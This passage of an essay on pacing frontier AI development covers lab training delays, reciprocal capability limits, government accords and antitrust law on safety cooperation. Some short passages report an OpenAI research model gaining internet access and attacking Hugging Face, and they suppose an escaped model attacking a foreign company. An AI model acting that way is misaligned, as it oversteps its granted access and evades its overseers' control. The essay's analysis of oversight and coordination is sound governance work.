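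A rival reading the assessment therefore has to rely on METR's judgment, and METR says that much of the hidden evidence has several plausible interpretations. Inspection can still work when evidence is hidden, because an inspector can confirm that a company is keeping its promises without revealing how close the race is. But METR was measuring how fast Anthropic was moving, and Anthropic had not yet agreed with anyone on a speed limit that METR could check.

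Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes a "race to the top", through which one company's promise might spread to others without an agreement. When a job candidate chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks the candidate to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few candidates do this, he writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says something similar sometimes happens with customers and the press.

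Rivals would then copy good practices for their own benefit, without needing to trust each other. Amodei admits that this works best for the leading company, which also speeds up the whole field by being ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race for superintelligence as well as a race for safety. He considers the safety standards at the "top" too low to justify this. He also worries that job candidates may praise a practice just to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead other companies about what attracts staff.

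### Who has actually slowed down?

OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August. It now trains its leading models without live internet access.

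OpenAI lost 11 days of work on its best models in the September pause, despite being in a close race. But it paused because of a fault in its own systems, which would have been a reason to pause even if it had no rivals, and it didn't ask its rivals to stop. The episode is evidence that a developer will accept a delay when it sees a danger to itself, but not that it will hold back for everyone's sake.

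Anthropic's delay was different because no incident prompted it. On 30 November, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft and to improve the model's alignment. Lotz reports that the company had also paused some model launches and would extend the delay if necessary (*Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, 2026).

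Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the news, according to a Reuters report cited in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

On LessWrong, commenters on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) asked whether anyone could verify the delay. One suspected that Anthropic might have just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake pause. Embedded evaluators could settle the question if they could see the company's earlier plans as well as its current computing use, because the pause delays pretraining only if Anthropic would otherwise have done some in those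 weeks.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group whose figures Gan used, estimates that the six-week delay has a median effect of 2 to 3 days, or about 6% of its length (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The figure comes from the group's computer model of AI progress, and Lifland thinks it is slightly too low. Research continues while the training run is on hold, so Anthropic can presumably start in January with better methods than it had in November.

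Amodei also promised a waiting period. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it in research to improve the capabilities of later models. The company describes this as an experiment. For legislation, Amodei proposed an initial wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days. Lifland's estimates suggest that waiting periods do much more than a single delayed training run:

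| Waiting period | Delay until AI can fully automate AI research | Delay until AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. They assume that the wait applies throughout the period of rapid progress and, for the longer version, to every small improvement from January 2027. A company that could exempt small improvements would lose less time. The comparison still makes sense, because each wait delays the model that would have helped build the next one, and the lost time can add up over several generations.

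No rival had announced a matching delay by early December. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leader that slows down alone gains mainly if its rival will also go slowly once it has caught up. If OpenAI and Google respond by slowing down too, Anthropic's delay could therefore do more good by prompting them than as a safety measure in itself.

### Can American companies slow down without China?

In September, Amodei wrote that an extra year or two to work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. He also acknowledged that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China, or Chinese projects that haven't slowed down will overtake them. In November, he wrote that this lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months. On these figures, if only American companies slowed down, they would use up their whole lead to gain at most a year, the low end of what he wants.

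Amodei hopes to protect the American lead with export controls while seeking coordination with China. Lifland reads Amodei's November essay as implying that a domestic slowdown could make the risks very small. The AI Futures Project disagrees because it expects safe superintelligence to require many years of slower development, longer than any American lead would last. It favors pausing AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then negotiating an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

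The disagreement is partly about how hard alignment is. If it takes one or two years, a longer American lead might provide enough time. If it takes a decade, a deal with China is close to essential, and tighter export controls could make that deal harder to reach. The group's plan also has a weakness, because a unilateral pause would use up part of the lead before anyone knew whether China would negotiate.

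Amodei has suggested starting with easier agreements. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he thinks a ban on narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, is the most feasible, followed by testing models before release, possibly under a global standards body, and then a speed limit on AI that improves itself. The speed limit is the only one of the three that would directly slow a race.

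### Could the companies agree on a common limit?

A reciprocal limit needs a quantity both sides can measure. In November, Pachocki proposed using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Lower loss usually means a more capable model. Companies would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and none would cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough.

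OpenAI published its own pretraining loss figures, covering 13 models since GPT-3.5, to start a discussion. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) examines the data. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, roughly seven times as fast.

Anthropic responded with a similar disclosure on 4 December. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's loss curve. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes that labs rarely share such data. This exchange revealed more than the 2025 safety tests did, because each company showed how its underlying technology had progressed over several years.

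Kaplan thinks loss alone would make a poor limit because it doesn't capture what a model learns in reinforcement learning, the later stage of training, according to *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng). OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, yet scores only 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

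A company could also change its training to make the loss look worse without weakening the model. And if the limit applied only to pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behavior. He would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

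More measurements would make a limit harder to cheat but also harder to negotiate, because each company would prefer the measures on which it had the most room left. Loss would also be hard to verify. It depends on the text used to measure it, and OpenAI used a private dataset taken from its own code. Rivals would need either common test data or an inspector who could run the test inside each company.

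OpenAI's leaders have endorsed the general idea of limits. Within hours of Amodei's November essay, they published *People must remain in control of the future*. Downes (2026), in a piece of the same title, quotes its two principles: there should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and companies should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Downes dismisses this as a way of saying that there are no limits. According to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026), Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures and human capabilities improve.

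Pacing means setting a limit that rises as safety improves, so the fact that the limit rises isn't a reason to dismiss it. Whether it works depends on who decides when to raise the limit. If each company judges its own safeguards, it can approve the next step whenever it feels under pressure. The Information's *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem* reports that Altman took employees through three proposals the industry had discussed, and expresses doubt that all the leading developers will easily agree on one.

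### What have governments put in writing?

Governments can force AI companies to take steps that the companies would otherwise only promise to take. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with US export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. These orders were expensive for the companies, but they restricted access to finished models without limiting research on the next ones.

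On 29 September, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general.) The accord encourages companies across the industry to take steps similar to embedding evaluators. Reuters (2026), in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

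The accord comes closest to a verifiable reciprocal commitment, because rivals accept the same written duties and an auditor will check each company. But the duties cover how companies manage safety, and none limits how fast they develop AI. The auditors are also due to start a month before the minimum standards, and the companies will choose their auditors and presumably pay them. The first real test will be whether an auditor reports a serious failing and how the company and the government respond.

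The United States and China have put less in writing. After Trump hosted President Xi Jinping in September, the White House announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. Such a channel requires very little of either side and could prevent a dangerous mistake. OpenAI needed days to realize that its own models had attacked Hugging Face. If an escaped American model attacked a Chinese company, China might think the attack was deliberate unless the United States could quickly explain. However, neither government can check that the other reports every incident.

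The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but gave no details. The Chinese account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke (2026) reports in *The AI arms race has a new front*. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said more specifically that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. According to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026), no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

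Spoken claims like Bessent's can be a step toward a treaty, but a government can later deny them or interpret them differently. "Involved" might mean that a person approves each strike, or only that a person switched the system on. Compliance with even a clear written rule would be hard to verify, since an inspector would have to see how each military uses its software in combat. Such a rule also wouldn't slow AI development.

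### Was the motive fear of loss or hope of gain?

If Drexler is right, rivals who expect great abundance will cooperate to share it. AI company leaders do expect abundance. In the September essay, Amodei writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and "create a world of abundance and empowerment". But he gives this as a reason to keep building AI. His reasons for slowing down are the speed of progress and the danger of losing control.

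He also writes that a coordinated slowdown would not sacrifice commercial advantage or America's lead. He points to Cold War treaties as a precedent for an agreement with China, since they limited the number of missiles but let each side keep its deterrent. Rivals who make such a deal reduce a danger they share and otherwise continue to compete. OpenAI's November statement is a little closer to Drexler's view because it presents human empowerment as a reason both to build AI and to limit it. But its two principles don't give any rival a share of the gains.

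Fear of a shared disaster partly overlaps with hope of gain. In Drexler's calculations, a party holds back largely because it could lose the expansion if its grab failed, and a company that fears an AI disaster may be afraid of losing the same thing. Such a company can offer its rivals caution, but they may stop needing it once they believe the danger has passed, whereas a share of the gains would still be worth having. At Shenzhen, the two governments spoke publicly of guardrails and human control, but neither proposed how to divide what AI might produce.

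## Who could lose when AI companies cooperate?

A deal between AI companies can be a Pareto improvement for the companies that sign it and still leave other people worse off. Customers may pay more and wait longer for better models. Smaller rivals may face rules that only the signatories can afford to follow. Engineers may earn less if their employers stop competing to hire them. Other countries may lose access to systems they depend on.

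### Two firms that slow down together

Suppose two firms together sell 20 million AI subscriptions at $20 a month, and each subscription costs $10 a month to serve. The firms agree to release their next models a month late, which saves them $30 million in research spending. Each subscriber waits a month for an improvement worth $4. The firms also agree to raise the price to $30, and 5 million people cancel. The table shows the effects of each part of the deal separately, over one month.

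| Part of the deal | The two firms | Their customers | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Later release | +$30 million | −$80 million | Less danger, if the firms use the time to make AI safer |
| Higher price | +$100 million | −$175 million | No change |

The $175 million is the extra $150 million that the remaining subscribers pay, plus about $25 million of lost value for those who cancel.

Unlike the price rise, the delay could still be good for the public, because it might make an AI disaster less likely. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, a month's delay is worth its net cost of $50 million as long as it lowers the chance of disaster by more than 0.05 percentage points. But the firms gain from the delay even if it does nothing for safety, so their willingness to agree to it is not evidence that it makes anyone safer.

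### What can rivals lawfully agree on?

The main US law against cartels, the Sherman Act, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains how courts apply it. Courts usually treat agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output as illegal *per se*, whatever the reasons for them. They judge most other agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harm. The two firms' price rise would be illegal even if they had promised to spend the money on safety research.

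Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks most safety cooperation would probably survive a legal challenge. The table sets out the main forms of cooperation. The table's warning about standards comes from Abbott (2026), *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*. Abbott is a former general counsel of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), one of the two federal antitrust agencies.

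| Form of cooperation | Likely treatment | What would add to the legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety findings | Rule of reason | Sharing prices or release dates too |
| Joint research and testing | Rule of reason, with extra protection for some contracts | Dividing up products or customers |
| Common safety standards | Rule of reason | Shutting out rivals without a technical reason |
| An agreed pause | Possibly illegal per se | Binding commitments to stop |

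The extra protection comes from the National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which requires courts to judge joint experiments, the testing of models and the exchange of research information under the rule of reason. Companies that notify the government can also limit any damages to the actual loss, instead of three times that amount. But a court can still find their project unlawful. The Act guarantees rule-of-reason treatment only to companies making or carrying out a contract, so informal cooperation between researchers might not qualify.

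The Act also excludes agreements that restrict the supply of products or divide markets. Two developers could use it to jointly design a test for dangerous capabilities, but probably not to agree to withhold any model that failed.

Uncertainty about antitrust law can discourage even lawful cooperation. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, suggests that fear of regulators may be why OpenAI and Anthropic tested only each other's public models in 2025. OpenAI's promise to assist a rival close to AGI also carries a legal risk. OpenAI could stop competing on its own, but the rival would presumably have to accept its help, and a court might treat that as an agreement to limit output.

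### Why is a pause the hardest case?

*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer would stop work on it and the other developers would stop work on similar models. They would resume once they had met agreed safety thresholds.

The legal risk of a pause depends on how it comes about. If each developer decides on its own to pause under public pressure, there is no agreement to challenge. If the developers sign a contract with each other, a court may treat it as an illegal limit on output. Separate contracts with the same auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. If a statute requires the pause, most of the risk disappears because the developers are obeying a law rather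 than conspiring.

A pause is more likely to last if companies make firm commitments, notify each other of failed tests, accept inspections and punish cheating. Felstead points out that these features also help to prove that an agreement exists. A voluntary pause is therefore the safest legally, but it gives each company the least assurance that its rivals will stop too.

Safety may not be a defence either. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States*, an engineers' association argued that competition on price would endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this a "frontal assault" on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to a monitored AI pause, since a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who had no part in the companies' dealings. But a company's lawyers would have to consider the risk of triple damages and years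 of litigation before a court decided.

Subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei called for a slower pace. They accused the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*), and they argue that slower progress makes their subscriptions less valuable. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for an exemption.

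The subscribers have to show an agreement. As Felstead notes, courts have held that rivals don't break this part of the law merely by watching and matching each other. The executives' public praise for Amodei's essay is weak evidence of a deal, and the one specific commitment Altman matched was about outside evaluators, not speed. A signed agreement to limit speed would give the subscribers a much stronger case.

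### Has the government made an exception?

In his September essay, Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption to begin. Officials have since given the companies little encouragement. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, reports that FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, giving a personal opinion, said "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both regulation and an antitrust exemption. He thought they wanted barriers to protect them from new competitors. The administration responded similarly to a request for a broad exemption, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

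Congress is divided over whether to exempt AI companies from antitrust law. Gold (2026), in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that at one point in 2026 senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defense policy bill. But Republican senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would agree to one.

Guidance from the antitrust agencies would be easier to get than a new law. The FTC and the Justice Department issued guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. These offered "safety zones" to partners with no more than 20% of a market, or to joint research that faced at least three comparable independent efforts. The leading AI developers would probably have been too large to qualify for either. In February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether to issue new guidance.

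The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, which backs startups, replied that the uncertainty hurts small companies most because they can't afford a legal analysis of every partnership. Its *Response to the FTC and the DOJ’s Request for Comment* (2026) asks for protections that take account of market power. Abbott wanted the agencies to say they would ordinarily leave joint research, safety testing and technical standards alone.

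*AI & Antitrust* (2026), a November survey of antitrust experts by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many still wanted guidance. One expert warned that industries have long set anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that antitrust agencies had the authority or expertise to weigh lost competition against other social benefits.

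Guidance would also leave companies open to private lawsuits like the subscribers'. Felstead therefore prefers legislation. Congress could amend the 1993 Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, last a limited time and are open to review. A narrower draft bill from the Law Reform Institute would exempt sharing information or assistance to deal with risks from advanced models. The bill would make it legally safer to warn a rival about a danger, but it might not cover an agreement to stop.

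### Would a slower pace protect the leaders?

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself. David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, accuses Anthropic of using fear of AI to win rules that only it can easily follow. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*, reports Sacks's prediction that a licensing agency would leave models waiting in long queues for approval and put the United States behind China. (The DMV is the office where Americans get driving licenses.)

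The media scholar Dave Karpf also thinks Anthropic would benefit, but he wants more government control. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects that Anthropic is winning the race and wants to impose on everyone else the tests it already uses. He thinks the industry shouldn't design its own regulation, however good its leaders' intentions. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse".

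Slowing down may be expensive for the companies, but a slowdown that binds all of them costs the leader less than it seems, because it also preserves the lead. A sacrifice that binds no other company, such as Anthropic's decision to delay its next training run, is better evidence of sincerity. Strict rules would be a poor way to protect the companies if, as Trump has objected, they would drive the companies "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

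Outside evaluators could show whether a company's safety claims are true, but Karpf doubts that they would stay independent. Bank supervisors have power because the government requires banks to admit them, while evaluators who depend on a company's goodwill could end up like Arthur Andersen, the auditor that failed to stop the fraud at Enron. Karpf adds that evaluators who work beside Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for jobs there. Amodei proposed in November that the law should require evaluators inside the leading companies. That would make their access more secure, but they would also need an employer and a salary independent of the companies they inspect.

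Rules can also exempt smaller firms. Amodei says Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage, often by exempting firms whose revenue or training spending is below a threshold. If compliance cost $20 million a year, it would take 0.1% of revenue at a company earning $20 billion but 20% at one earning $100 million. Exempting companies with revenue below $500 million would cap the cost at 4% of revenue.

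A size exemption helps open models less, because anyone can download and adapt them. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, compares restrictions on open models to approval rules so expensive that generic drugs never reach the market. Amodei says he wants to leave room for open models while addressing their specific risks. Developers can't recall an open model after release, which is a reason to test it more carefully beforehand. But the same tests could remove a leading company's cheapest competitors, and a regulator would need evidence that each test reduces a danger.

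### Do we want more rivals or fewer?

Even if the leaders are sincere, their cooperation could leave a few companies with enormous power. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, Carvalho (2025) describes a scenario, which he considers extreme, where governments that want growth and fear foreign rivals give AI companies a separate set of rules. The companies use this advantage to absorb other industries and become partners of the security services. They can then punish a country or a business by cutting off its AI. Once machines do most of the work and fighting, elites have less reason to maintain democracy or public services. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical safeguard, and an antitrust exemption could be an early part of the separate rules he fears.

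Some countries already worry about losing access to leading American models. According to Kahn, the British government is studying what would happen to consumers and businesses without them, partly because the US government restricted foreign access to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June.

Yet in the race models of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, and of Gan, more competitors can bring more danger. A regulator worried about concentration would encourage new developers, while one worried about the race might prefer fewer developers. The invented figures in this table show why the two could disagree even if they accepted the same facts.

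| | Chance of an AI disaster | Chance that one company gains unchecked power |
|---|---|---|
| Two developers | 10% | 12% |
| Five developers | 16% | 4% |
| Five developers under a common safety rule | 11% | 4% |

Without the common rule, a regulator who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should prefer five developers, because their chances add up to 20% with five developers and 22% with two. A regulator who thinks a disaster is twice as bad as the other outcome should prefer two. Under the common rule, both regulators would choose five.

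Governments could therefore set the pace of AI development by law and use antitrust law to keep the companies separate. That works only if the law covers every serious developer, and inspection gets harder as the number of developers grows. It also gives more power to the government that sets the pace, which would not reassure anyone who fears an alliance between the state and the companies.

### How could outsiders judge a deal?

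Outsiders should first ask who took part in the negotiations. Customers, smaller developers and workers need someone who can object on their behalf before the companies sign an agreement. An elected government can raise some of these objections, but it answers only to its own citizens. For example, British users of Fable 5 had no vote in the American decision that cut off their access.

The public should also be able to read the terms and see what information the companies exchange. OpenAI and Anthropic published the results of their 2025 tests of each other's public models, so customers and critics could study them. If they privately exchanged results for unreleased models, each might be able to predict the other's launches. Some safety information is too dangerous to publish, but an independent administrator could hold it and pass on only what each company needs, which is one of the safeguards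 Abbott recommends.

A deal should restrict no more than safety requires. In the example of the two firms, the later release might pass this test, but the higher price wouldn't. An agreement not to hire each other's researchers might slow the race, but it would also hold down the researchers' pay, and Abbott would not protect agreements on wages. If the danger comes from one capability, the companies should consider withholding that capability before delaying the whole model.

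Finally, the restrictions should expire. Without an end date, a temporary precaution could protect the leading companies for years after the danger had passed. But a fixed final date can weaken cooperation, because a company has less to lose by cheating just before the deal ends. A pause might work better if it lapsed after six months unless an outside regulator found that the danger remained. The companies would have to keep justifying the pause, and they wouldn't know which period would be the last.
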